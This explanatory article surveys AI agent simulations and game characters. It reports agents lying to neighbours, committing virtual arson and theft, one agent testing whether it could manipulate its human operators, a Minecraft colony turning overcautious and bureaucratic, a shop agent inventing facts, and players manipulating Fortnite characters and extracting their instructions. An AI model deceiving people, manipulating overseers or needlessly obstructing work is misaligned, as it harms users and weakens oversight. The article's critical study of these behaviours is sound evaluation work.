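The agents' instructions explain some of the crime. Every agent had to maintain its "influence", and the instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to gain it, though they also described physical violence as criminal. The arson tool's description reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Some roles also encouraged harmful behavior. The conflict mediator was supposed to manufacture conflict, through physical confrontation if necessary, and the intelligence specialist was supposed to take what it could.

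Akkil and colleagues deliberately included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. The crime counts therefore measure how each model resolved contradictory instructions, not how often it would commit crimes without encouragement. The comparison between models is still informative because they all received the same text. Claude's agents committed no crimes, while Gemini's agents committed hundreds.

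Claude's agents did less well on honesty. Akkil and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to search all 70,489 logged actions for deception, then checked each suspected case against the town's records. In a typical lie, an agent that still had credits told several neighbours that it had none left and was about to shut down. The researchers confirmed 18 deceptive messages in the Claude world, seven in the mixed world, four in the Grok world and three in the Gemini world. They excluded another 11 from the Claude world because the agents had spread false claims as part of an experiment of their own.

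The Claude figure is less serious than it looks. A lie told to five neighbours counts as five, and the 29 suspected messages came from about six episodes. The Claude agents also had 15 days to lie, while the Grok agents had about four. Still, a count of crimes alone would have made the Claude society look entirely well behaved.

The check against the records also showed that the automatic judge was unreliable. Of the 28 messages it flagged as deceptive in the mixed world, the researchers could confirm only 12. It had marked some truthful complaints about theft and arson as fabrications. The researchers found about 25 offers to buy votes in the Grok world, but they could confirm only two completed vote trades across all five worlds. No bribe to harm another agent succeeded in any world. Researchers who count suspicious messages without checking what followed will overestimate corruption.

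### Do agents pick up bad habits from their neighbours?

The mixed world makes it possible to compare how the same model behaves among different neighbours. Grok's agents committed crimes in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other and in 0.4% in the mixed world. Claude's agents committed no crimes among themselves and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues call such changes normative drift, and conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on the population around it.

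The case of Kade, a Claude agent, shows how this happened. Another agent, Flora, which ran on Gemini, had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Kade committed no other offences in 4,122 actions. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, but retaliation explains the episode equally well. Nobody burned down a house in the all-Claude world, so Kade had no such attack to retaliate for there.

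Kade's clean record in the all-Claude world is also weak evidence by itself. Kade took 1,826 actions there, and at its crime rate in the mixed world it would have committed only one or two crimes. The absence of crime among all ten Claude agents is stronger evidence.

It is less clear why Grok improved. Akkil and colleagues attribute the improvement to a "low-violation majority" around Grok's agents, but elsewhere in the paper they describe Claude's agents as surrounded by a "high-violation majority". Two of the ten agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes. Both ran on Gemini, but the third Gemini agent committed only three. The choice of model therefore does not fully determine how an individual agent will behave, and two or three agents per model are too few to show what other factors matter.

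Crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. The simpler explanation, given in the company's article, is that seven of the ten agents died. Akkil and colleagues wonder whether the agents had developed some restraint.

The three survivors then tried to replace the dead. They proposed a new member called Lux, and the invisible administrator program marked the proposal as implemented. Two of the survivors, Kade and Lovely, wrote a welcome letter, and the group adopted a protocol for the newcomer's arrival. Lux never appeared, because the program had not created it. The preparations show that the agents could plan together for days, but they had relied on the program's incorrect record.

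### Fifty agents and one piece of fertiliser

Y Combinator Labs, the research arm of a start-up investor, and Olam Labs, which builds test environments for groups of agents, tried a larger group in Minecraft. They published the results on 30 October 2026, according to Morooka's *50体のAIに『マインクラフト』で文明づくりさせたらどうなるか* (2026). Y Combinator Labs' *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, with three hours and one goal: "Build a thriving civilization." The agents played through Mineflayer and could send direct messages, look one another up in a directory and store files on a shared computer.

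The 50 agents cut down almost every tree within reach in the first 90 seconds. One of them, Ada, also became their leader without an election. Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* reports that Ada's name was first in the directory and that 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first message to Ada. Ada then wrote a plan for the settlement, and others began to ask for Ada's approval. Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* adds that the group divided into fishers, cooks, couriers and keepers of the stores, although the researchers had not assigned any jobs.

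On the colony's first night, monsters, which appear in Minecraft after dark, killed agents 22 times before the twentieth minute. Agents who died lost only their equipment, but a line about each death went into a shared log. The agents then abandoned many of their more ambitious projects and spent the following nights crowded into shelters. After the third night, Ada told them to stop optional building and distant exploration and to wait in closed, lit shelters for short tasks.

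This caution limited the food supply, because agents that stay indoors gather little food and hungry agents are less able to go out and find more. An agent called Ines began keeping a list of who was hungry and approving withdrawals from the food chests, even for a single cooked fish. Agents also asked permission before clearing grass. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one wheat block, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*.

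Some of the rules addressed real problems. Berliner Zeitung reports that Ada threw a roast chicken to a hungry agent called Noor, and a third agent, Esme, picked it up and ate it. In Minecraft anyone nearby can collect a thrown item. The agents reviewed the incident without assigning blame and sensibly decided to put rations in chests labelled with the recipient's name. But they also became preoccupied with throwing. The English word for it appeared in seven messages before the incident and 125 afterwards, 85 of them warnings.

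The 50 agents sent about 5,900 messages in three hours, or roughly 39 per agent per hour. The four Gemini agents that killed the dragon averaged about two. Dying had little consequence for either group, but the Gemini agents kept going through hundreds of deaths. The two groups differed in too many ways to isolate the cause. They used different models, and the Gemini agents had a definite goal that gave them a reason to leave the shelter. The 50 agents' goal, "Build a thriving civilization", included no particular task or end point, so an agent could regard keeping everyone safe indoors as progress.

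Y Combinator Labs compares the colony's behaviour to that of agents that write software, which can also fixate on one step or role and become overcautious. This comparison is based on the impressions of people who use these tools, and it doesn't show whether game results carry over to such work.

Y Combinator Labs also had teams with different models compete in games. In one, ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents played ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents at Bed Wars, in which each team defends its own base and attacks the other's. According to Tom's Hardware, the GPT agents chose more aggressive and elaborate strategies. When a fault in the tools stopped agents from breaking blocks, the GPT agents diagnosed it and shared workarounds, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible.

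GPT agents also won six of seven games of Mindustry, a strategy game that combines building with defence. The researchers thought the GPT agents acted like a hive, whereas the Claude agents had one leader but made decisions more democratically. Seven games is a small sample, and two equally good teams would split them 6–1 or 7–0 about one time in eight.

### What recurs, and what the experiments can establish

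Agents divide up the work in almost all of these worlds. This is unsurprising in Smallville and Emergence World, where the researchers gave each character a job, but more interesting in Project Sid and the 50-agent colony, where they did not. Copies of the same model with the same instructions need some difference between them before they can specialise, and a trivial one may be enough. In the colony, one agent became the leader because of the order of names in a directory.

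Agents also write rules readily, but the rules do not always accomplish much. In Emergence World, the Claude and mixed societies together added 47 articles to their constitutions. Agents could also vote to extend their abilities with new tools, but across all five worlds they created two and used them nine times in total.

Early events had lasting effects in both recent experiments. Akkil and colleagues found that the five worlds had clearly diverged within the first week, and the Minecraft colony turned cautious after its first 20 minutes. One plausible reason is that agents record what happens to them and reread it before each decision, so a bad start keeps affecting their choices. None of the researchers tested this, for example by erasing a colony's death log halfway through a run.

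Whole societies died out only in Emergence World, which was also the only one of the four worlds where death permanently removed an agent from the group. Characters in Smallville could not starve to death, and Minecraft agents came back after dying. The extinctions therefore do not show that Emergence World's agents were worse at living together.

| Study | Agents in one world | Length | Control or comparison |
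|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | 25 | 2 simulated days | Versions with parts removed, for interviews only |
| Project Sid | Up to about 1,000 | About 4 hours | Versions with parts removed, in smaller groups |
| Emergence World | 10 | 15 days | The same town with different models |
| Agents in Games, colony | 50 | 3 hours | None |

Emergence World has the clearest comparison between whole societies, since Akkil and colleagues changed only the model. But because the ten agents in each world talk, trade and fight with one another, each world is closer to one observation than to ten, and one early punch can set off everything that follows. The researchers ran each setup several times and found the general outcome consistent, but they published detailed figures for only one run of each and say that the numbers varied. They therefore make no statistical claims about which model is better.

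The Minecraft colony was a single run with a single model, as Berliner Zeitung points out. It cannot show whether the bureaucracy came from the model, the size of the group, the shortage of food or the vague goal. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the run and change one of these at a time. Y Combinator Labs has published its software, which makes this possible, and has started a new colony of 25 agents running on GPT-6.1 Terra. Both the model and the size differ from the first colony's, so a different outcome would not show which change caused it.

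## Do results from virtual worlds hold outside them?

Several builders of virtual worlds want to use them to predict what agents will do elsewhere. Y Combinator Labs compared its timid Minecraft colony to agents that write software, and Emergence AI drew lessons from its towns for agents in business. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026), Emergence AI considers its platform the best way to find out how AI can behave in the real world. Whether a result carries over depends largely on its cause. A fault in an agent's memory stays with the agent in other settings, but the number of arsons in a virtual town depends on whether agents there are able to burn down houses.

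### Why test agents in a virtual world?

Akkil and colleagues compare the usual tests of AI agents to exams, in which an agent gets one task in a tidy setting and a score within hours. A company that uses agents for customer service will run them for weeks or months, alongside other companies' agents. Over that time, an agent rereads its own notes and reacts to the others, so a small bias can grow into a large one. People can't check every action without slowing the agents down to human speed.

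In a virtual world, agents can run for weeks and fail without hurting anyone. The operator can also run tests that would be too risky with real customers, such as sending the agents a phishing message or cutting off their supplies, to see whether the damage spreads and whether the agents recover.

Andrzejewski, who built a Minecraft agent for a hackathon on agent security, wants a test world that resembles reality, where other people can repeat the experiment, observers can see what the agent is doing, and experimenters can change the world. Minecraft clearly does well on the last three. Its resemblance to reality is more doubtful, since he bases that claim on the game being three-dimensional and having many players.

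His agent had to fill an area of 100 by 100 by 320 blocks with diamond blocks and leave everything outside it alone. Each command could place at most 32,768 blocks, so the job needed about a hundred commands. The agent placed only diamond blocks at first, but it switched to diamond ore on the 14th action and placed gold ore on the 22nd. Over the next 20 actions it moved on to something like a castle of gold, glass and other valuable blocks. The drift began at roughly the same point in several trials.

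The agent could see its original instructions and its last ten actions. Andrzejewski suspects that one odd choice stayed in that list and made the next odd choice more likely. He added a second model with no memory of the run, which periodically checked the agent's actions and reminded it of the goal. The agent succeeded in none of five attempts without the second model and in all five attempts with it.

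These failures crashed a few of his games. They give some reason to expect the same problem elsewhere, because an agent that sorts invoices may reread its recent actions in the same way. But the models he used are old, and newer ones may drift later or less.

### Agents that know they are in a game

A language model has learned from many novels and games, so if its instructions place it in a small town full of feuding characters, it may continue the story as a writer would. Its behaviour would then reveal little about what it would do with a real bank account. Andrzejewski told the agent that it was "an all-powerful god named 'Diamond Maximizer'" and that it should use its power creatively, so building a castle of gold was not far out of character.

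In Emergence World's mixed-model town, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary it called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The blogger reamby, in *The World that deleted itself*, considers this the most honest moment in the experiment. But a model trained on enough tragic fiction could write the same line without feeling anything like despair, so the diary isn't enough to establish whether Mira felt any.

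Mira also appears to have noticed that people were watching. In the company's article, Akkil and colleagues report that it began treating the human operators as experimental subjects, testing whether its billboard posts could manipulate them. Mira was one of the two agents that committed nearly all the crimes in that town. Its crimes may therefore be poor evidence of what the same model would do if it believed its neighbours were real.

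Akkil and colleagues connected the towns to real weather and news partly so that the agents would respond to events that no experimenter had written. These connections make a town less predictable, but they don't make it convincing, because an agent could still recognize that the town is simulated.

Even if an agent is only playing a part, its motive sometimes doesn't matter. An agent that plays an arsonist with a real tool does real damage, and an agent can also mistake a real system for a game. Simulated behaviour is therefore worth taking seriously as a possibility, though these points don't show how often it would occur outside virtual worlds. The role-play objection is also weaker against dull failures. The GPT-5-mini agents let their energy run out, which makes a poor story, and an agent in any setting could forget to do what keeps it running.

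### How many runs would be enough?

In Emergence World, all ten Claude agents survived and all ten Grok agents died, but each town counts as roughly a single observation. If the choice of model made no difference and towns survived or died by luck, one surviving Claude town and one dead Grok town would be no surprise. With three towns per model and three survivors, there are 20 possible sets of surviving towns. In two of them, all the survivors run the same model, so luck would produce this result one time in ten. With five towns per model and five survivors, this happens in two of 252 possible sets, and the chance falls below 1%.

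Andrzejewski's ten attempts have this form, with five failures before his fix and five successes after it. Luck is an unlikely explanation, but he also reworded the agent's instructions during the project, so the second model may not account for all of the improvement.

Akkil and colleagues report consistent outcomes over "several" runs of each town. If that means five or more, the model almost certainly affects whether a town survives. But they don't give the number, and the logs they released cover only one representative run of each type. Readers would need the number of survivors and crimes in every run to judge the comparison. For example, the difference would be convincing if the Gemini towns had between 500 and 900 crimes and the Grok towns between 100 and 300, but the published figure of 683 would be weak evidence if the Gemini towns ranged from 50 to 1,200.

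To test the claim that an agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours, the researchers would have to run the mixed town repeatedly and give the roles to different models each time. Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role, because the risk researcher broke the rules in 0.07% of its actions when it ran on Claude and in 3.6% when it ran on Grok. However, the Claude version lived in the mixed town and the Grok version lived among other Grok agents, so their neighbours also differed.

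They also suggest that an operator could predict a town's fate from its first week. Researchers could test this by making predictions about new towns after a week and counting how many come true.

Fifteen-day runs with ten agents take time and money, and Akkil and colleagues do not claim to rank the models, which is a fair defence of their paper. It is a weaker defence of the company's article, which describes a "fundamental trade-off" between creativity and stability based on one town that had both the richest conversations and the most violence. Since the towns had clearly diverged within a week, the company could also run shorter experiments and repeat them more often.

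Some researchers already average results over several runs. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation in Generative Agent Social Simulations*, Vera, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) gave groups of five agents plans for an evening out that contained dangers, such as jumping from a roof into a swimming pool. The agents periodically reviewed their plans, and a separate model judged whether the changes made them safe. Averaged over eight runs, agents running on Claude made 75% of the unsafe plans safe, compared with 58% for Qwen-VL and 55% for GPT-4o mini.

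Eight runs across three models is fewer than three per model on average. The results also varied more between situations than between models, from 20% for GPT-4o mini when a plan combined several risks to 98% for Claude when the danger was fire or heat. A study that tested only one kind of danger could have reported a much higher or lower figure.

### The tools that the designers chose

Agents in Emergence World could commit arson only because the designers had written an arson tool. As reamby points out, results about a model's behavior in a designed world partly reflect the design.

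Real systems contain dangerous tools too, however. An agent that manages files can usually delete them, and its owner wants to know whether it will obey an instruction not to. Akkil and colleagues stated the prohibitions in the town's constitution, each agent's instructions and the tool descriptions. Every agent had the same tools and read the same prohibitions, so these do not explain the differences between models.

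Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) make nearly the opposite complaint in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*. They think most simulated societies are too closed, with fixed tasks and narrow measures, and so leave out much of what happens in real ones, such as collapsing institutions and changing values. They want worlds that change along with their inhabitants, and they regard unpredictability as desirable.

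Feeding live data into a virtual world may well produce more interesting societies, but it makes the results harder to check. If the world develops differently every time, researchers need many more runs to separate the effect of the model from everything else. Emergence World's operators can switch off the live weather and news when they want to repeat an experiment under the same conditions.

### Studies by companies with something to sell

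Emergence AI's article about the towns concludes that training alone can't reliably keep agents within limits, and that future systems need "formally verified safety architectures", which are software controls that engineers have mathematically proved correct. The company, which Fortune (2026) describes as an enterprise AI start-up, builds agent systems for businesses and could profit if its customers agreed.

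The company's commercial interest may also affect which explanations it prefers. According to Live Science, the project's researchers said the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. If so, a platform for long experiments would be especially valuable. But the first punch in the Grok town came within hours, and the Claude agents committed no crimes in 15 days.

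Akkil and colleagues have an interest in the result, but that doesn't make their data false. They released their prompts, settings and logs, and they published findings that don't fit a simple story, including the lies in the otherwise orderly Claude town. An outsider could use the logs to work out why the paper and the company's article disagree about the number of crimes in the mixed town. But the logs can't replace a new run of the towns by an independent group.

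### A simulated shop and a real one

The most direct way to test whether a simulation predicts reality is to give an agent the same job in both. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has done this with vending machines. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson gave an agent $500 and a simulated machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent emailed suppliers, ordered stock and set prices. A language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula determined how much customers bought.

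Each model ran the business five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried the task ended with $844. Claude's results varied widely, and its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. In a typical failure, an agent assumed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine, and interpreted the failure as a crisis. One Claude agent decided that the business had closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Agents rarely recovered from such episodes. The breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the agent's memory filling up, so a larger memory might not have prevented them.

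In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent found suppliers, set prices and used the office chat system to talk to customers, mostly Anthropic employees. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the business started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

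| Failure | Simulated machine | Real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on something that did not exist | Assumed that goods had arrived | Invented a talk about restocking and an account for payments |
| Escalating when events contradicted it | Reported a routine fee to the FBI | Threatened to change its restocking service, then contacted security |
| Failing to recover | Usual | Returned to normal by itself |
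| Giving in to customers | Not possible | Frequent discounts and some free goods |

The strangest episode in the real shop resembled behavior already seen in the simulation. The agent insisted that it had discussed restocking with someone who did not exist, and became annoyed when an Andon Labs employee corrected it. It then announced that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after wrongly concluding that the episode had been an April Fool's joke.

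The simulation did not predict how the shop would lose money. Employees talked the agent into discounts, and one asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others then wanted cubes too, and the agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. In the simulation, a formula set the number of cans sold, so no customer could ask for a discount. The simulation therefore tested whether the agent could keep track of the business, but not whether it would resist pressure from customers.

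This evidence comes from only one shop, run by a newer version of the model that did well in the simulation. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools for tracking costs mostly avoided losses, although people could still talk them into bad deals.

### Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

Andon Labs could have language models play customers who haggle, but this would help only if the models behaved like real customers. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then answered a standard social survey in the role of each person. People don't always give the same answers twice, so the researchers had the participants repeat the survey two weeks later. The model's answers matched a person's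 answers 85% as well as the person's own later answers did.

Simulations more often give a model a short description of an invented person than a two-hour interview with a real one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, evaluated the more common method using 30 tests from 15 published studies of people's security and privacy attitudes and behaviour. Four tests compared attitudes, 11 compared behaviour, and 15 checked whether the simulation preserved known relationships, such as the link between concern about privacy and willingness to share information.

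For each test, Li and colleagues created as many simulated participants as the original study had, with a similar mix of age, sex, education and income. They scored how well the group's answers agreed with the published result, from 0 to 100. The 12 models' average scores were between 50 and 64. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family, and GPT-4.1 came last. Tests of behaviour had the lowest average of the three kinds of test, about 56 when the participants had only demographic descriptions.

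Even a score of 56 is less impressive than it sounds. In the behaviour tests, Li and colleagues divide the rate of a behaviour in one version of an experiment by the rate in the other version. If this ratio, r, lies between 1 and 100, the score is:

score = 50 + 50 × (ln r ÷ ln 100)

If the experiment has no effect on the simulated people, r is 1 and the score is 50. If 70% of them reveal something on a casual website and 50% do so on a formal one, r is 1.4 and the score is about 54. The formula doesn't include the size of the effect in real people, so a simulation that exactly matched a real ratio of 1.4 would score about 54, while one that exaggerated it to 10 would score 75. The behaviour scores show whether a simulation gets the direction of an effect right, but they are a poor guide to how accurately it reproduces the size.

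Individual answers are more informative than averages. In one test, 759 simulated people said how often they shredded personal documents. When the descriptions used to simulate them covered each person's general attitude to privacy, 461 gave the highest answer and 125 mentioned practical obstacles, such as not owning a shredder. When the descriptions directly addressed the topic of the test, 754 gave the highest answer, which is more uniform than a real population would be.

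In another test, however, the more specific descriptions worked better. With these, all 100 simulated people gave false information to a website without a privacy policy, but only 21 did so when the site linked to one. With the general descriptions, nearly everyone lied in both cases. The kind of description that produces the most realistic customers therefore depends on the question.

Li and colleagues asked for single answers to surveys and scenarios, so they did not test whether a simulated person stays realistic over 15 days in a town. The newest models they tested were GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash. Better models have since come out, but in the study newer models scored only slightly higher than older ones.

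### Does harm inside a simulation count?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public database of harmful events involving AI. One entry, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation*, concerns Emergence World. The database classifies it as an AI incident, meaning that harm has occurred, rather than a hazard, meaning that harm could plausibly occur. The stated reason is that the agents' arson, theft and assaults caused "harm to virtual communities and property". The page labels both the summary and this reasoning as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat its contents as the OECD's official views.

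The classification is hard to defend. The houses belonged to programs, the company that ran the town had deliberately made it possible to burn them down, and nobody lost anything. If human players had built the houses, they would have lost something, and the event might reasonably count as an incident even though the fire was virtual. It might also count as one if the agents could suffer, but the AI-generated reasoning includes no claim that they can.

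The label matters because people use such databases to count incidents and follow trends. If simulated arson counts, a company that deliberately provokes failures in a safe place will have a worse record than one that never tests its agents. The entry's other argument, that similar agents could cause harm in real use, is a reason to call the experiment a hazard rather than an incident, and even that requires evidence that the behaviour would carry over.

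### Measuring how closely a simulation matches reality

World models are learned simulations in which agents such as SIMA 2 can practise. In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI argue that regulators should ask whether a simulated environment is accurate enough for its intended use. A convincing picture is not enough evidence of this, since a generated building can look sound without having a stable structure.

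The worst case arises when developers train and test a system in the same simulation. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a simulation that understates how easily cars skid in the rain. A self-driving car trained in it learns to drive too fast, then passes the test because the test contains the same mistake.

Existing benchmarks for world models measure things like the visual quality of generated video, whether it respects everyday physics, and how useful it is for training robots. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of these benchmarks gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. Their brief discloses that Fei-Fei Li, a co-author, runs World Labs, a company that makes world models, though the conclusion does not obviously benefit her company.

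The brief covers physical environments, where engineers can compare a simulated skid with a real one. It does not discuss simulated societies, where the nearest equivalent is a comparison like the one between Andon Labs' two shops. Zhang and colleagues want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop shared evaluation methods. They also want people other than the developer to both choose the test conditions and run the tests. Until those methods exist, they would keep the current safety rules for physical systems and continue to require rigorous field tests.

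## What do AI characters do in games that people play?

Andon Labs' simulated shop had no pushy customers, so it could not test how an agent would respond to them. AI characters in commercial games regularly deal with pushy players, and some players talk to them mainly to get them to make mistakes. Studios that use these characters therefore have to decide how much to let them improvise.

### Scripted and improvised characters

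A conventional game character speaks from a dialogue tree. For example, a writer gives a castle guard an opening line, the player picks one of perhaps three answers, and each answer leads to another prepared line. A behaviour tree controls what the guard does. The software repeatedly checks conditions, such as whether an enemy is near, and carries out the first action that fits. The guard repeats himself and cannot answer a question the writer did not anticipate, but the studio knows every line he can speak.

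A character driven by a language model has no such list of lines. Epic Games offers both scripted and model-driven characters to people who build islands, the games that users publish inside its shooting game Fortnite. For a scripted character, the island's maker writes the conversation by hand. Epic's *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* explains that for a model-driven character, the maker writes a persona, a description of who the character is and what it knows, and the model generates the dialogue as the conversation goes on. One of Epic's examples is a grumpy cat who is sure that aliens abducted its owner.

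Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) gives the example of a player who wants to enter a tournament and must reach a certain level, then convince a character that they are worthy, before the city gates open. A dialogue tree could offer only the arguments its writer had thought of. A language model lets players make up their own, but nobody at the studio has read the character's reply before the player hears it.

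### One question, from the microphone to the gate

When a player walks up to the guard and says, "I've beaten everyone in the village. Will you let me in?", the game captures the speech until the player stops. Many systems then turn it into text with a separate speech-recognition program, while Epic sends the audio directly to a language model that answers in text. The company used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for this in April 2026, but according to Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, it has since moved to models it hosts itself.

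Along with the player's question, the model receives the persona text, which instructs it to play a guard and describes how he talks and what he knows. The island's program can add the current state of the game, such as the player's level, because the model has no direct access to the game. The model also receives the earlier conversation, so that the guard doesn't greet the player again after every sentence.

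The model then writes a reply and can also fill in a small form for the game. Epic Games' *Create a Persona in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* calls this structured output. The island's maker defines an action by giving it a name, a description of when it applies and the kind of data it should return. For the guard, the form might have one field recording whether the player has made a good case. Ordinary code, not the model, then reads the field, checks the player's level and opens the gate or leaves it shut.

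A filter checks the reply while a voice model from the company ElevenLabs speaks it. The event list in Epic Games' *NPC Persona component* shows that the character begins speaking before moderation has finished, so a player may hear the start of a line that the filter goes on to reject. A later event contains the final message, which is either the original or a stock replacement. Epic doesn't explain this order, but waiting for the filter would lengthen the pause before each answer, and in April 2026 the company acknowledged that responses were slower than it expected them to be in the finished version.

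Epic's characters remember much less than the villagers of Smallville did, because their memory clears after each round of the game. Within a round, characters in the same voice channel automatically receive one another's conversations with players. This is useful if the guard and the innkeeper are friends, but in a detective game each suspect would know what the player had told the others.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

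On 16 May 2025 Epic put a talking Darth Vader, the villain of the *Star Wars* films, into Fortnite's main mode. The first player to recruit him, along with the rest of the team, could talk to him by pressing a button. Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025) named Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 as the models behind him. He spoke in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had played the part in the films and died the year before. Jones's estate had agreed to its use.

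The Vader persona handled odd subjects well. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* quotes him telling a player that "The Force is a far more potent ally than any Jeep Wrangler." He did worse with players who wanted to embarrass him. According to Kotaku, the streamer LoserFruit used a swear word in a question about food, and Vader repeated it while telling her that "such vulgarity does not become you". PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) describes clips in which he also used sexual phrases and swore at players. Fortnite's social media account explained one offensive line as a reply to a prompt about "carcinogens". The player had presumably steered him towards a British word for a cigarette.

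Both replies are hard to prevent because they made sense in context. A stern Vader would scold a player for swearing, and the word for a cigarette has a harmless meaning. A filter that checks a reply's meaning may let such lines through. A list of forbidden words would stop them, but it would also block harmless uses of those words, and players would look for words that only sound like forbidden ones.

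GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* quotes Epic as saying that it changed the game within 30 minutes to correct the swearing. But this fixed only lines that players had already found. The clips can't show how often Vader gave bad replies, because people share the conversations that went wrong and not the thousands in which he discussed tactics. Epic's announcements give no error rate.

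The company had prepared for some of this with instructions to the model and filters on its output. Somebody who examined the game's AI code found the instructions, which Game File reports covered romantic and sexual language, politics, negative body image and human trafficking, among other subjects. Troublemakers could use such a list to decide what to try. The instructions leaked through the code, not through anything Vader said, so a studio could prevent this kind of leak by keeping the text on its own servers. It is harder to ensure that a model never reveals its instructions to a player who asks cleverly. Epic also warned that players who repeatedly tried to make Vader break the rules could face penalties.

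The other dispute was over the voice. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA accepted that performers and their estates may license digital copies of themselves, but other actors had been imitating Vader in video games, and the union wanted to negotiate over the work they would lose. It filed a charge against Llama Productions, the company through which Fortnite hires union actors, for replacing human performers without notice or bargaining. The US National Labor Relations Board's case record, *Llama Productions LLC* (2025), dates the charge to 19 May 2025. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* relayed social media posts from 31 July saying the union had withdrawn the charge, but the board still listed the case as open in September.

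### Epic's rules for other people's characters

Epic wrote Vader's persona and could correct it. In April 2026 it began letting island makers write their own personas, though makers could not publish them at first. It also added rule 1.22 to its *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026). Makers may not create a persona that plays a date, romantic partner or other intimate companion, or design one to give medical or mental health guidance or to get around Epic's safety systems. A maker who breaks these rules can lose their account.

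Fortnite makers have been able to publish islands with AI characters since 30 July. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) also announced ready-made voices and personalities for 36 Fortnite characters. Epic recorded professional actors who had agreed to have their performances used for voice models, and said it would talk to the unions and to the characters' previous voice actors. It has since locked the personas of 17 well-known characters so that makers can't edit them. It also keeps AI characters out of islands built around other companies' brands.

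Locking protects a character that many players know, but it limits what the maker can write for it. Epic's privacy promise also involves a trade-off. The company doesn't store players' voices, and it receives a text record of a conversation only if a player reports the character. A child who is convinced by a character's bad advice won't report it, so Epic may never learn of it. Players younger than 13 need a parent's permission to talk to the characters.

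### Secrets, mistakes and invented facts

Most of a character's mistakes are more mundane than swearing. Epic describes a restaurant cashier who tells a customer about perfecting its craft in the kitchen. The character's creator fixes this by adding one instruction that confines the cashier to the register and another that identifies who works in the kitchen. Without the second instruction, the model would be left to invent a cook when a customer asks about the food.

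A maker can also write an excuse for not answering into a character's persona. Epic's sample fortune teller, Gizellda, blames the stars when a client's future isn't clear. This lets her decline to answer without breaking character and ruining the scene, as a guard would by announcing that he is a language model.

Secrets are safer in ordinary code than in a character's persona text. Suppose a guard admits only players who know a password. If the persona text contains the password, a player may get it out of him by posing as his captain and asking him to repeat his orders. If the password is only in the code, the model passes on the word the player offers and the code checks it, so the guard can't reveal a password he was never given. The program can also add facts to a persona during play, so that a witness learns the murderer's name only when the plot reaches that point. But the maker then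 has to plan those stages in advance, which is some of the scripting work that the language model was supposed to replace.

Structured output limits what a character can do, but it doesn't improve the model's judgement. If a guard character has to record on a form whether the player has made a good case, the player may get the gate open too early by telling the guard to put "yes". In a game this spoils a puzzle and harms nobody, but the same trick would be serious if the action reached a real computer.

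The form can also contain invented facts. One of Epic's sample actions requires the model to return the current time in US Eastern Standard Time. A language model has no clock, so unless something else supplies the time, the game will receive a guess in the correct format. A maker should request only information the model can get from the conversation, such as whether the player has asked for the time, and let the game look up the rest.

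### Aura Guidance in EVE Online

The makers of the space game EVE Online took a more cautious approach. On 17 February 2026 they released Aura Guidance, an assistant for new players, which *EVE Evolved* (EVE Online, 2026) describes in unusual detail. Aura Guidance is more a help system than a character with a story, but it also has to give correct answers about an invented world.

The game already has a chat channel, Rookie Help, where experienced players answer beginners' questions. The team analysed 5.8 million messages from January to September 2025 and found 706,000 genuine questions. The most common one appeared only 176 times, or 0.025% of the total, so a page of frequently asked questions would have helped very few players. Beginners also often failed to understand the answers, because explaining one unfamiliar term tends to introduce another.

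The team built a bank of tens of thousands of question-and-answer pairs from this chat. For each question, a program checks whether it is general enough to help others and whether somebody answered it properly in the next ten messages. If both are true, the program removes names and links, rewords the pair in general terms and stores it.

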